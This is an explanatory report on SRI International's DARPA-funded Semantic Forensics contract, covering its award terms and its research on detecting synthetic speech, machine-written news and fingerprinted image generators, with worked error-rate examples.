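# SRI International's work in DARPA's Semantic Forensics program

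## What did DARPA hire SRI to do, and for how much?

In July 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US Department of Defense, awarded SRI International a four-year contract worth about $11 million under its Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) program. The program paid companies and universities to develop software that could find falsified text, audio, images and video, check whether the material came from its supposed source, and judge whether somebody had falsified it to do harm. SRI, a nonprofit research institute in Menlo Park, California, led one of the four teams building the program's analysis algorithms, with partners at three universities.

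SemaFor followed an earlier program, Media Forensics (MediFor), which began in 2016 according to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025). MediFor's algorithms looked for tampering in images and video. Each scored an item's integrity, and other algorithms combined the scores into one so that an analyst with thousands of items could start with the most doubtful. SemaFor added text and audio. Its program manager, Matt Turek, said in remarks quoted in GovCIO's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media* that SemaFor would also try to establish where media came from and what its makers intended. Turek compared such tools to a spam filter, saying they are useful but don't replace sound policy or a skeptical public.

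### The problem DARPA set

In 2019, when DARPA drew up the program, many detectors looked for statistical fingerprints, the traces that a generation or editing tool leaves in pixels or sound frequencies, for example. *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (Turek, 2019), a briefing for prospective bidders, included a text example, a tool called GLTR that marks each word of a passage by how easily a language model could have predicted it. Language models of the time used predictable words more often than people do, so a passage made up mostly of such words was more likely to be machine-generated.

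Forgers can also study these fingerprints, and according to DARPA's *SemaFor*, a little more work on algorithms, or a little more data or computing power, was often enough to fool a detector that relied on them. DARPA therefore wanted software that also examined meaning. DARPA's *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) Frequently Asked Questions* (2019), written for bidders, defined "semantic" broadly to cover words, signs, sounds and things visible in a picture, the relations among them, and their relations to the real world. The definition excluded the noise pattern of a camera sensor, which DARPA considered fairly easy for a skilled forger to hide.

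DARPA's usual example of a semantic inconsistency, or error of meaning, was a synthetic face with mismatched earrings. Such faces were then commonly made with generative adversarial networks, which train one neural network to produce images and another to distinguish them from real ones. Each earring might look perfectly real even though the two did not match. DARPA expected automated generators to make many semantic errors because they learned from examples alone.

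DARPA based its main argument for the program on this. It said that a forger has to get every detail right, while defenders "only need to find one, or a very few, inconsistencies." Suppose, as an invented example, that a fake news story contains twenty details that software can check, and the generator gets each one right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent, so a defender with perfect checks would catch about 64 percent of fakes.

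But real checks make mistakes, and the chance of a mistake also grows with the number of checks. If each of the twenty checks independently flags 1 percent of authentic stories by mistake, about 18 percent of authentic stories will fail at least one. Honest reporters also get details wrong, so finding one error is enough only if the error is real and rare in honest work. DARPA was aware of part of this problem. Turek asked bidders how their software would recognize "spurious inconsistencies", which arise when a program misinterprets a photograph or recording and then finds a conflict that isn't there.

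The argument also depended on how good generators were at the time. When DARPA (2021) announced the program's research teams, Turek said that automated generators "currently" had great difficulty getting all the semantics right. Better generators would make fewer such errors, leaving defenders with less to find. DARPA nevertheless kept to the same reasoning for years. In its 2019 solicitation, reproduced in HigherGov's *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2019), it described purely statistical methods as "quickly becoming insufficient". In its budget document for fiscal 2025, quoted in Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*, it called them "now insufficient" and still described errors of meaning as the defenders' opportunity.

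### One false story, three tasks

Turek's briefing used an invented news story to show bidders what the software would have to do. The text is dated April 1, 2019, and bylined Bob Smith of a news agency called NewsWire. It describes a "vast, violent group" that gathered in the rain outside the US Capitol to protest Social Security cuts. With it are a photograph, a video and a sound recording in which a speaker thanks a cheering crowd for coming out on a "beautiful spring day".

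Detection means deciding whether media was generated or manipulated. The software would compare the parts of this story with one another. The text, pictures and sound all fit the word "protest" but not "violent", and the speaker's welcome doesn't mention the rain described in the text.

Attribution means inferring whether media comes from the person or organization named as its source. In the example, Smith is a technology reporter who does not cover social events. The vocabulary suggests a different writer, and NewsWire uses images differently in its articles. The software should identify the byline as false.

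Characterization means inferring whether somebody falsified the media for a malicious purpose. Turek's evidence here was the number of mismatches (in weather, behavior, place and topic), the unsupported word "violent", and the false use of a trusted agency's name. DARPA took malicious intent to mean falsifying media to provoke a harmful reaction in the real world, for instance by making a story more polarizing and more likely to spread.

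Characterization looks like the hardest of these tasks. Turek pointed out in DARPA's *Uncovering the Who, Why, and How Behind Manipulated Media* (2019) that film studios have long used computer editing to entertain, so evidence of editing does not establish the editor's intent. The evidence in the NewsWire example does not directly reveal a motive either, because a careless writer might call a peaceful crowd violent without meaning any harm. The briefing rated existing tools for detecting errors of meaning as "limited" and listed no existing ability to characterize intent automatically.

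### How DARPA planned to measure success

A detector usually gives each item a score, and its user chooses a threshold above which an item counts as fake. In a test on 20 real recordings and 20 fakes, a low threshold might miss only 1 fake but wrongly flag 6 real recordings, while a high threshold might flag no real recordings but miss 8 fakes. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of real recordings. If that happens at 3 missed fakes and 3 false alarms, the equal error rate is 3 in 20, or 15 percent, and a lower rate is better.

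For the program's own targets DARPA used a pair of numbers, the share of fakes caught and the share of authentic items wrongly flagged. The targets grew stricter over three phases:

| Phase | Length | Fakes caught | False alarms | Accuracy in ranking items by malice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18 months | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| 2 | 18 months | 85% | 8% | 80% |
| 3 | 12 months | 90% | 5% | 85% |

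The same percentages applied to detection and attribution. The material was also to become harder, moving from single news articles and social media posts to collections of reports about one event.

Turek's briefing listed some existing results alongside these goals. People caught about 60 percent of deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos that imitate a real person. Audio detectors had reached an equal error rate of 4 percent, which means they caught 96 percent of fakes and raised false alarms on 4 percent of real recordings. That is numerically better than SemaFor's final target, but SemaFor's targets were for stories that mixed several kinds of media, and the briefing described the state of the art as statistical, narrow or both.

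Given 1,000 authentic stories and 10 false ones, even a detector that met the final target would flag 50 authentic stories along with 9 false ones. Analysts would have to sort through all 59, which helps explain why DARPA wanted the software to rank items by malice and show its evidence.

### Who did what

In March 2021 DARPA announced eleven lead performers, its term for organizations it pays to do research in its programs. The software company Kitware, Purdue University, SRI, and the University of California, Berkeley each led a team that wrote algorithms for detection, attribution and characterization. Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories led work on a prototype system, which was to combine the four teams' results and explain them to analysts. PAR Government Systems supplied data and ran the evaluations.

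Five more teams studied what forgers might do next and devised test problems. NVIDIA contributed media generators. Google, working with the reseller Carahsoft, advised on threats to large internet platforms, and New York University provided a link to the city's media companies. Accenture Federal Services assessed whether the tools would help the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign disinformation. The fifth team was from Systems & Technology Research, a defense research company.

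DARPA's rules barred the organization that evaluated the tools from writing algorithms or building the prototype. DARPA also would not give one institution both an algorithm award and the prototype award.

Algorithm teams such as SRI's had to supply software that returned scores and supporting evidence in a form Lockheed Martin's system could read. The scores had to be calibrated, so that a given number meant the same thing for every item. The teams also had to attend week-long hackathons, and the plan called for an evaluation every eight months. PAR would provide sample data, but DARPA told bidders that algorithm teams would have to find their own training data.

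The agency also said that a strong proposal would handle all four kinds of media and all three tasks. It emphasized English and included fakes made by hand as well as those from automated generators. DARPA was most interested in inconsistencies that a forger could avoid only with far more data or computing power, or with new algorithms, and it did not require any team to catch every possible inconsistency.

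### The contract

The Defense Department announced SRI's $10,991,741 contract, HR0011-20-C-0124, on July 23, 2020, in its daily list of large contracts, which ClearanceJobs' *Defense contracts valued at $7 million and above* reproduces. At signing, DARPA legally committed $1,713,323, about 16 percent of the total, from its 2020 research budget. The notice lists Menlo Park, Baltimore, Buffalo and Pittsburgh as work sites. DARPA expected the work to finish in July 2024, which matches the 48 months of the three phases.

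This was a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, under which the government repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a dollar fee that both sides agree on at the start. The fee stays the same if the research costs slightly more or less than planned. Agencies often buy research this way because nobody can reliably predict what solving a new problem will cost. The government bears most of the financial risk, and the contractor generally must make its best effort within the budget but does not guarantee a result. The notice does not divide SRI's total into costs and fee.

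DARPA awarded SRI a contract for $10,991,741. *Is it real or manipulated?*, an article on SRI's own site, describes the award as a "$10.9 million grant". Agencies use grants to support work that serves some public purpose, and contracts to buy something for the government's own use. The intended users were mainly intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and law enforcement. The article's figure is also slightly low, since the amount rounds to $11.0 million.

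The notice records 37 offers, as do the notices for Kitware, PAR and Lockheed Martin. The number evidently counts every proposal DARPA received under the SemaFor solicitation, for any part of the program, so it doesn't show that SRI beat 36 rivals for the same job. If each of the eleven lead organizations won with a single proposal, about three in ten proposals succeeded.

SRI's project was called Multi-Media Analysis Leading to Intent and Semantic Evidence, or MALISE. The name, with "semantic" misspelled, is the title of the award notice in SamSearch's *MULTI-MEDIA ANALYSIS LEADING TO INTENT AND SEMATIC EVIDENCE (MALISE)* (2020). An automatic summary on the same page wrongly describes the project as open for proposals, although the notice already names SRI as the winner. The project's name suggests that SRI meant to address intent as well as detection.

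The principal investigator was Martin Graciarena, a senior manager of computer science in SRI's Speech Technology and Research Laboratory. In SRI's article, Graciarena describes a plan to examine language, attribution, images, video and audio together, because a forger may get each nearly right but still leave something wrong with the whole. According to the article, SRI was building some of the detectors into OLIVE, its speech-processing platform.

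SRI names its partners as the University of Maryland, the University of Washington and the University at Buffalo. The Defense Department's notice lists Baltimore and Buffalo, which match two of these partners. It also lists Pittsburgh, which matches none of them, and it lists no place in Washington State. Neither SRI nor the department has explained the difference.

### How the award compares

SRI's contract was typical in size for the program. Kitware did the same kind of work and received about 9 percent more; SD Québec's *Contract Awards by US Department of Defense* (2020) reproduces its award notice. PAR's record is in HigherGov's *HR001120C0126*, and SAM Daily's *HR001120C0129 Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2024) gives the amount for Systems & Technology Research. ExecutiveBiz reported Lockheed Martin's contract, which came through the Air Force and was the largest of the five.

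| Lead organization | Role | Value at award | Obligated at award | Expected end | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lockheed Martin | Prototype system | $14.8 million | $2.6 million | October 2024 | ExecutiveBiz |
| Kitware | Algorithms | $11,947,912 | $1,733,340 | July 2024 | SD Québec |
| PAR Government Systems | Data and evaluation | $11,920,160 | $1,500,000 | June 2024 | HigherGov |
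| SRI International | Algorithms | $10,991,741 | $1,713,323 | July 2024 | ClearanceJobs |
| Systems & Technology Research | Threat studies | $4,849,836 | Not listed | Not listed | SAM Daily |

Together these contracts come to about $54.5 million. The program as a whole cost more, since six other organizations also led teams.

All of these are amounts at signing. DARPA later extended PAR's contract from June to December 2024 and cut its value by 6 percent, to $11,223,430. SRI's contract may have changed too, so the 2020 notice doesn't show how much DARPA finally paid SRI or when the work ended.

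The contract's statement of work, which sets out what SRI had to deliver, is not public. We also don't know how the money was divided among SRI and the three universities, or among speech, text, images and video. DARPA told bidders in 2019 that it would not disclose how it split the program's funding between algorithms, the prototype, evaluation and threat studies. The best available guide to SRI's obligations is what DARPA asked of every algorithm team, which was considerably broader than speech.

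## How did SRI detect synthetic speech?

In 2022, SRI's Speech Technology and Research Laboratory published two methods for detecting synthetic (computer-generated) speech. One judges whether a whole recording of a known person is real or synthetic. The other looks for synthetic words inserted into a real recording. Fake voices come mainly from text-to-speech programs, which read text aloud in the target's voice, and voice-conversion programs, which make one person's recorded speech sound like another's.

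### Imitations of a known person

Text-to-speech software needs a lot of a person's transcribed speech to imitate that person well. Politicians and celebrities are easy to imitate because plenty of theirs is online. *Speaker-targeted Synthetic Speech Detection* (Castan, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) argued that defenders could use the same material. Most detectors at the time looked only for artifacts in the sound, such as unnatural rhythm or clipped high frequencies, and a forger could hide many of these with background noise, music or compression. The SRI team also gave its software real recordings of the person, a step known as enrollment, to compare with a doubtful recording.

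Castan and colleagues acknowledge DARPA's support under the SemaFor contract. Sandia National Laboratories also paid for part of the research.

The software first removes silences, then measures the energy in the speech at different frequencies many times a second. Speech software usually makes these measurements on a scale modeled on human hearing, which gives less detail at high frequencies. SRI spaced its filters evenly instead, because synthetic speech tends to have artifacts near the top and bottom of the frequency range.

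A neural network called xResNet, a design from image recognition, then condenses each 2.5-second stretch into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it. SRI trained the network to tell real speech from fake. Let *s* be the similarity between a clip's embedding and a reference direction that the network learns for real speech, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the opposite. For a real clip the training penalty is log(1 + e^(α(m₀ − s))), and for a fake it is log(1 + e^(α(s − m₁))). The constant α sets how steeply the penalty rises, and m₀ is larger than m₁. The penalty is small for a real clip only if *s* is above m₀, and for a fake only if *s* is below m₁. Training gathers real speech into a tight cluster and lets fakes fall anywhere outside it. The team hoped this would keep the network from learning to recognize only the generators in its training data.

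The training data included about 53,000 real and 53,000 synthetic clips from a public collection called Fake-or-Real, and more from ASVspoof 2019, a research challenge on fake speech. The team made another 30,000 synthetic clips with two text-to-speech programs. It also added copies of the training clips with echo, noise, music or compression.

The system uses information about the speaker at the scoring stage. Probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), a statistical method common in speaker recognition, compares an embedding from the enrolled recording with one from the recording being tested. It estimates how likely the pair would be if both recordings were real and if the second were fake. The score is the logarithm of the first likelihood divided by the second. A final calibration step scales and shifts the score so that 0 means the evidence favors neither side. With natural logarithms,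 a score of 2 would mean that the evidence is about seven times as likely if the tested recording is real.

The 2022 model didn't use phonetic information, which describes how a speaker pronounces individual sounds. SRI added it in a version for OLIVE, documented in *dfa-speakerSpecific-phonetic-v1*. *Detecting Synthetic Speech*, a 2025 patent application, describes a system of this kind. A speech-recognition network, trained to identify sounds in the context of their neighbors, processes the recording. The system takes values that reflect pronunciation from one of the network's inner layers and combines them with the frequency measurements before it makes the embedding. The system might then detect a fake because its pronunciation of a sound differs from that of people in general or of the enrolled person. SRI's documentation gives no error rates, so it's unclear how much the phonetic information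 helps.

### How well the speaker-specific method did

Castan and colleagues tested the method on ASVspoof 2019 (67 speakers), on recordings from the Voice Conversion Challenge (17 speakers), and on clips from the YouTube channel Speaking of AI that imitate 22 celebrities and characters. The YouTube clips had background noise and music, and the team thought listeners would find them hard to tell from the real voices. Every trial compared an enrolled recording with a real or fake recording of the same speaker.

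The team compared its method with three others. The first was an ordinary speaker-recognition system, trained on 234,000 recordings of 14,630 people and no fake speech. The second was the same system with its scoring stage retrained on real and fake speech. The third was xResNet alone, without enrollment. The table gives equal error rates.

| Test recordings | Speaker recognition | Speaker recognition, retrained | xResNet alone | SRI's method |
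| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 38% | 22% | 43% | 5% |
| Voice Conversion Challenge | 29% | 23% | 29% | 7% |
| Speaking of AI | 9% | 8% | 41% | 7% |

SRI's method had the lowest error on all three, but it only narrowly beat ordinary speaker recognition on the YouTube clips, which were the closest to the threat the team had in mind. The speaker recognition software had not been trained on any fakes. The imitations evidently still differed from their targets in ways that it could detect.

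It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from knowing the speaker. The team trained the scoring stage on other speakers from the same collection, while xResNet alone had no such training. xResNet alone also did surprisingly badly, since guessing would give an error of 50 percent. The laboratory's other paper, *Detecting Synthetic Speech Manipulation in Real Audio Recordings* (Rahman, Graciarena and colleagues, 2022), reports an error of about 8 percent on ASVspoof 2019 for a similar network, also without enrollment. Neither paper explains the gap. Testing SRI's full method with someone else's real voice enrolled would have shown more clearly how much knowing the speaker helped.

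In another test, the team trained the scoring stage on the ASVspoof and Voice Conversion Challenge recordings and tried it on the YouTube clips. Its equal error rate was 3.8 percent, compared with 6.5 percent for the retrained speaker-recognition system. Its error rate was also lower than the 7 percent in the table, perhaps because the scoring stage had much more training data.

But finding the threshold that gives an equal error rate requires knowing which test recordings are fake, and an analyst has to choose a threshold beforehand. At the threshold implied by the calibration, SRI's method wrongly classified about 17 percent of recordings, averaged over real and fake, compared with 3.5 percent at the best possible threshold. (These are half the costs printed in the paper, 0.34 and 0.07. The paper seems to use a scale where always giving the same answer has a cost of 1, because otherwise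 the best threshold would do worse than the equal error rate, which is impossible.) When the team adjusted the calibration with three more 30-second recordings of each real speaker, the average error fell to about 12.5 percent, a useful gain from so little audio, but most of the calibration problem remained. DARPA had asked its algorithm teams for calibrated scores, so this problem matters as much as the 3.8 percent equal error rate.

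### Words inserted into a real recording

A forger can also change the meaning of a real recording by inserting a few synthetic words. This partially synthetic audio can be harder to detect because most of the recording is authentic. Rahman and colleagues found only two existing datasets of it, one in English and one in Mandarin. They acknowledge DARPA funding without naming a contract, and two of their test sets came from SemaFor.

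Their system works much like the speaker-specific one but doesn't require enrolling the speaker. It slides a window along the speech and uses xResNet and PLDA to score each position. With the paper's settings, each window covers about five seconds and starts a tenth of a second after the previous one. A file's overall score is usually the average of its window scores, which can hide a short insertion. Rahman and colleagues instead smoothed the scores to reduce the effect of any single odd value, then averaged only the highest 5 percent.

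A 30-second recording with a two-second synthetic insertion has 251 windows, about 31 of which contain the whole insertion. In an invented example where positive scores mean synthetic speech, those 31 windows score 3 and all the others score −2. The average across all windows is about −1.4, so the recording looks real. The highest-scoring 5 percent, about 13 windows, average 3, which indicates synthetic speech.

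The cost is that a real recording may also have a few windows that happen to look synthetic. Averaging everything would cancel them out, while the 5 percent rule picks them. This may be why the rule did worse on the entirely synthetic fakes of ASVspoof 2019, where it raised the equal error rate from 6.9 to 8.9 percent. On all four sets of partially synthetic audio it did better:

| Test set | Synthetic part | Whole recording | Error, all windows | Error, highest 5 percent |
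| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PartialSpoof | 0.5–2 seconds | 3–5 seconds | 13.8% | 10.6% |
| SRI's own set | 2–3 seconds | 20–30 seconds | 16.7% | 10.3% |
| SemaFor hackathon | 4–5 seconds | 10–15 seconds | 18.6% | 11.5% |
| SemaFor evaluation | About 1 minute | 3–4 minutes | 3.1% | 0.0% |

An older statistical model, with the same 5 percent rule, had error rates of 30 percent on SRI's own set and 39 percent on the hackathon set.

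The table doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the sets differ in other ways. The hackathon recordings had heavy noise, including factory and riot sounds, and came from newer generators. The perfect result comes from 345 recordings of a single speaker, made with two generators that SRI had also used in training. The PartialSpoof results are puzzling, because each clip fits in one five-second window and both scoring rules should therefore give the same answer. The team probably handled short clips in a way the paper doesn't describe.

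Rahman and colleagues cautioned that their detector might be relying on the abrupt joins between real and synthetic speech in the test sets. They expected it to struggle with smoother insertions and with ones shorter than half a second. Very short edits are still difficult to detect in 2026. The detector in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) usually misses a single replaced word or short phrase.

### Finding where the insertion is

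The 2022 method could indicate that a recording contained synthetic speech but not where, which Rahman and colleagues left for future work. Since every window has a known position, an obvious next step is to mark the ones with high scores. *Detecting Synthetic Speech* (2024), a patent application, describes a very similar system that keeps a timestamp with each score, compares the score with a threshold, and shows the user which parts of the recording scored above it.

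Window length limits how precisely the detector can mark synthetic speech. With five-second windows, a two-second insertion affects every window that overlaps it, and together those windows span about twelve seconds. Shorter windows would narrow that span but give the detector less speech to judge in each window.

SRI published an example of OLIVE analyzing a recording in which someone had inserted synthesized speech at two places. OLIVE marked two regions, and SRI says both were correct. The display shows these detections on the same time axis as the waveform and the spectrogram (a picture of the sound's frequencies over time). An analyst could then check whether the recording means something different without the marked regions. The example shows that OLIVE could locate insertions, but SRI does not give an error rate or say how long the inserted regions were.

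It's also unclear whether OLIVE's customers received this feature. SRI's *Plugin Documentation* labels deepfake audio detection a "global" task, which means it gives one score for the entire recording. Tasks that report start and end times have a different label. The example may come from a research version.

### The detectors in OLIVE

OLIVE consists of plugins, modules that each do one job, such as identifying a language or a speaker. SRI has documented four plugins for detecting deepfake audio. *dfa-spoofnet-v1* describes the earliest. The speaker-specific plugin and a general one, described in *dfa-global-v1*, followed in OLIVE 5.5.0. *dfa-end2end-v1* describes a newer design.

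| Plugin | First release | What it uses | Window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| spoofnet | OLIVE 5.3.0 | Frequency measurements | 3 seconds |
| speakerSpecific-phonetic | OLIVE 5.5.0 | Phonetic information and an enrolled speaker | Not stated |
| global | OLIVE 5.5.0 | Frequency measurements and phonetic information | 1 second |
| end2end | OLIVE 5.7.1 | A large speech model trained beforehand, which SRI adapted | 4 seconds |

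Only the speaker-specific plugin needs enrollment. The user supplies a labeled recording of the real person, generally at least 30 seconds long, and then submits a suspect recording with the name of one enrolled speaker. With three or more enrolled recordings, the user can also turn on the calibration adjustment from the 2022 paper. Positive scores indicate real speech. In SRI's sample output for the actor Adam Driver, two clips from a real talk score 0.73 and 0.92, and two imitations score −0.44 and −1.09.

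In the global and end2end plugins, positive scores mean synthetic speech, so anyone combining either of them with the speaker-specific plugin has to reverse one set of scores. Spoofnet returns separate scores for natural and synthetic speech. In the global plugin's documentation, SRI first explains that a score above 0 means synthetic speech, but a few lines later writes that positive scores count as real.

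The speaker-specific plugin does not identify the speaker, so the result may be meaningless if a user compares a recording with the wrong person's enrollment. SRI also says the plugin does not cover professional impressionists, because their speech is human and lacks the artifacts that the plugin detects. The general plugins are worse at detecting speech from voice-conversion programs that edit the waveform directly than speech from text-to-speech programs based on neural networks. SRI calls detection "a cat-and-mouse game" and does not guarantee that any general plugin will detect fakes from a new generator.

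The end2end plugin accepts low-quality recordings with 8,000 samples a second, but SRI warns that these may lack useful evidence because they contain no frequencies above 4,000 hertz. This plugin also needs the most computation. It takes almost an hour to analyze an hour of audio on one thread of an ordinary processor, compared with under four minutes on a graphics processor.

All three general plugins average over the whole recording. The spoofnet and global plugins average the window scores, which Rahman and colleagues found unreliable for short insertions, and end2end averages the embeddings before scoring. A user who suspects that somebody altered one sentence in a long interview would probably do better to cut the recording into pieces and score each one.

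According to SRI's *A game-changing multimedia processing platform for national defense and commercial innovation*, OLIVE's detection of manipulated media uses technology from both SemaFor and MediFor. The plugin pages don't show which parts came from which program, because they don't name a funder. The speaker-specific plugin is the easiest to connect to the SemaFor contract because it closely follows the method of Castan and colleagues. There is no such paper for the end2end design. SRI later extended OLIVE beyond audio, and its *Open Language Interface for Voice Exploitation (OLIVE) 6.1.0* lists new plugins for detecting fake images and fake faces in video.

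## How did the team detect machine-written news and falsified images and video?

Like SRI's speech detectors, text detectors might fail on generators they were not trained on. In *Threat Scenarios and Best Practices to Detect Neural Fake News*, Pagnoni, Graciarena and Tsvetkov (2022) measured how much accuracy a text detector loses when a forger switches generators or uses a familiar one in a new way. Graciarena led SRI's SemaFor project, and the other two were at the University of Washington. The paper cites SRI's contract number.

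The team tested only whether a machine had written a passage, not whether it was true. Such a detector would pass a lie written by a person and flag an accurate summary written by software. The researchers noted that people still wrote most online disinformation and that most machine-written text was harmless.

### Training a text detector

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, picking one, and repeating. With random sampling, it can pick any word, in proportion to its probability. Top-k sampling limits the choice to a fixed number of the most probable words, 40 in these experiments. Nucleus sampling limits it to the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to a set total, here 96 percent. Each setting produces a slightly different style.

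The team's detectors were also language models. One was RoBERTa, which had learned English by filling in missing words. The team trained it on passages labeled human or machine until it predicted the labels well. The human passages came from web pages that OpenAI had used to train its generator GPT-2. Some of the machine passages came from GPT-2 itself, as OpenAI had released 250,000 texts from each of the model's four sizes. The team produced more with two larger generators, GPT-Neo and GPT-3, by giving each a few words of human text to continue.

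When the training and test passages came from the same generator with the same settings, accuracy ranged from 99.5 percent for the smallest GPT-2 to 92.8 percent for GPT-3. Guessing would score about 50 percent. The team's fitted curve shows accuracy falling by only about 2 percent each time the generator becomes ten times larger, but it is based on six generators, all much weaker than those of 2026.

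Short passages were a bigger problem. On text from the largest GPT-2 model, detection accuracy fell from 96 percent for passages of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 86 percent at 64 tokens, about the length of a long tweet, and 76 percent at 32.

### What a forger can change

Pagnoni and colleagues grouped forgers by what they could afford to do. The cost estimates date from 2020, and the team expected costs to fall.

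| What the forger does | Estimated cost | What is new to the detector | Reported worst accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses an existing generator | $0 to about $130,000 | Sampling settings | 92.8% |
| Fine-tunes an existing generator | $100,000 or more | Subject and style | 74.2% |
| Trains a new generator | $100,000 to over $1 million | The generator itself | 64.8% |

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained generator on a narrower set of texts, which in these experiments were news articles about COVID-19. The team used GPT-3 to represent a new generator and tested a detector that had not been trained on its output.

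A defender doesn't know which generator a forger will use, so the team recommended the minimax choice, which is the detector with the lowest worst-case error rate across generators. The table gives the accuracy of two detectors, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on COVID news from fine-tuned generators. Both had trained only on general web text from GPT-2 XL.

| Fine-tuned generator | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
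| GPT-2 small | 75.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-2 medium | 75.9% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2 large | 90.7% | 94.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 69.6% | 78.6% |
| GPT-Neo | 79.5% | 74.3% |
| **Worst result** | **69.6%** | **74.3%** |

ELECTRA is the minimax choice, although RoBERTa would be better against a forger known to use GPT-Neo. (The average printed for RoBERTa, 81.5 percent, doesn't match these rows, which average 78.3 percent. One of the two identical figures may be a misprint, but that wouldn't change the worst result.) The guarantee covers only the five generators in the table, so a forger using a different one could do better.

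For the same reason, the team trained its detectors on text generated with nucleus sampling. Detectors trained on top-k text lost an average of 43 percentage points when the forger switched to random sampling, and those trained on randomly sampled text lost 29 points on top-k text. Detectors trained on nucleus-sampled text lost 9 points on randomly sampled text and gained 2 on top-k text.

This also means the 92.8 percent in the first table is too optimistic. It comes from a test in which forger and defender both used nucleus sampling with GPT-3. The team had no GPT-3 text generated with other settings, but a forger who switched to random sampling would probably have lowered the figure.

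### Shortcuts, and how to avoid them

A detector can score well by learning an accidental difference between its two sets of training text. The COVID articles came from an existing dataset whose processing had left extra spaces before punctuation marks. The generators' text had no such spaces. A detector trained on this material was 99.9 percent accurate, but only 60 percent accurate on text without the difference. The team found the cause with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of a text contributed to the detector's decision.

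Removing stray spaces is easy, but a defender first has to notice them. Differences in subject or source can mislead a detector in the same way and are harder to remove.

Training on a stronger generator usually helped. Detectors trained on text from the smallest GPT-2 model lost an average of 26.5 points when tested on text from the largest, while those trained on the second largest lost only 2.1. Detectors trained on the largest GPT-2 also did well on the smaller ones. But a detector trained on GPT-3 did poorly on GPT-2, and the team couldn't say whether the detector had learned another shortcut or the generators really differed.

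ELECTRA's better average on the COVID news may come from its original training, in which it learned to spot words that another model had substituted. That task is closer to detecting machine-written text than filling in missing words is.

The team also combined three detectors, each trained on one sampling method. A single detector was 94.4 percent accurate on a mixture of text from all three methods. A majority vote raised this to 95.5 percent, and logistic regression, which learns how much weight to give each detector, raised it to 96.0 percent, removing more than a quarter of the errors. Each kind of text in the test was one that a detector had been trained on, so the result doesn't show that combining detectors helps against a new generator or subject.

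### Releasing a detector with each generator

Pagnoni and colleagues concluded that developers should release a strong detector with every new language model, along with samples of its output and of the human text used to train it. Matching samples would let other researchers train detectors with fewer accidental differences to rely on. The results on GPT-3 support this recommendation, since a detector trained on its text was 92.8 percent accurate, compared with 64.8 percent for one that wasn't.

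The proposal to publish detectors would help less against fine-tuned generators. A RoBERTa detector trained on web text generated by GPT-2 XL was 96 percent accurate on more of that text, but only 70 percent accurate on COVID news from a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 XL. A forger who trains a generator privately won't publish a detector.

Later SemaFor work supports the team's account of the weaknesses. DARPA's *About Analytic Catalog*, last updated in March 2024, lists the program's tools, including three text detectors from Arizona State University, all with a contact at Kitware. One adapts to a new generator without labeled examples of its output, so it doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. Another looks for a change of style across a series of tweets, because single tweets are too short. The third, J-Guard, uses conventions of journalistic writing to make detectors harder to fool,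 and its average loss under attack was as low as 7 percent. The catalog gives no accuracy figures for unfamiliar generators, so it doesn't show that anyone had fixed the weaknesses.

### Images and video

Releasing a detector can also help forgers, because they can train a generator against it until the detector misses the generator's output. *Responsible Disclosure of Generative Models Using Scalable Fingerprinting* (Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues, 2020) raised this problem for images and proposed building fingerprints into the generator instead. Two of the researchers were at the University of Maryland. It appears to be the only paper on images, video or cross-media checks that names SRI's contract, and it also credits MediFor.

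In their method, the developer gives each user a slightly different copy of an image generator. Each copy has its own fingerprint, a random string of 128 zeros and ones. One neural network converts the string into numbers that rescale the generator's internal filters, which leaves an invisible pattern in every image the copy produces. Another network, which the developer keeps private, reads the string back from the image. Making a new copy takes about five seconds.

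The decoder recovered more than 99 percent of the digits, with a small loss in image quality. The developer counts a match when at least 121 of the 128 digits agree. A random string would match any given fingerprint about three times in 10²⁸. In tests with up to 100 fingerprinted generators, the method separated real images from fakes and identified the right generator every time.

Fingerprinting an image generator works only if the developer cooperates, and a forger can use a generator without a fingerprint. The fingerprint identifies the copy of the generator that made an image, and so perhaps the user, which is narrower than DARPA's idea of attribution.

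Other Maryland papers on images and video acknowledge SemaFor but cite only the solicitation number, HR001119S0085. That number doesn't identify SRI's contract, because it also appears on Systems & Technology Research's award in SAM Daily. The University at Buffalo profile of Siwei Lyu, who studies media forensics, lists a DARPA project called Semantic Information Defender, which Kitware describes as its own team's system. Buffalo's SemaFor papers therefore can't be assumed to be SRI's work either, and none of those on images or video is known to cite SRI's contract.

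### Do clues from different media add up?

SRI hoped to expose false stories by examining all the media in them together. The idea is similar to DARPA's argument that a defender needs to find only one error. Whether it works depends on how the system combines the clues.

Suppose that a system runs ten independent checks, each of which catches 30 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real stories. The chance that all ten miss a fake is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, so at least one check fires on 97 percent of fakes. But the chance that a real story passes all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the system also flags 40 percent of real stories. Requiring more alarms changes the balance:

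| Alarms required | Fakes caught | Real stories flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 97% | 40% |
| At least 2 | 85% | 9% |
| At least 3 | 62% | 1% |

Ten weak checks can therefore make a fairly good detector. The two-alarm rule comes close to DARPA's second-phase target of an 85 percent detection rate and an 8 percent false-alarm rate.

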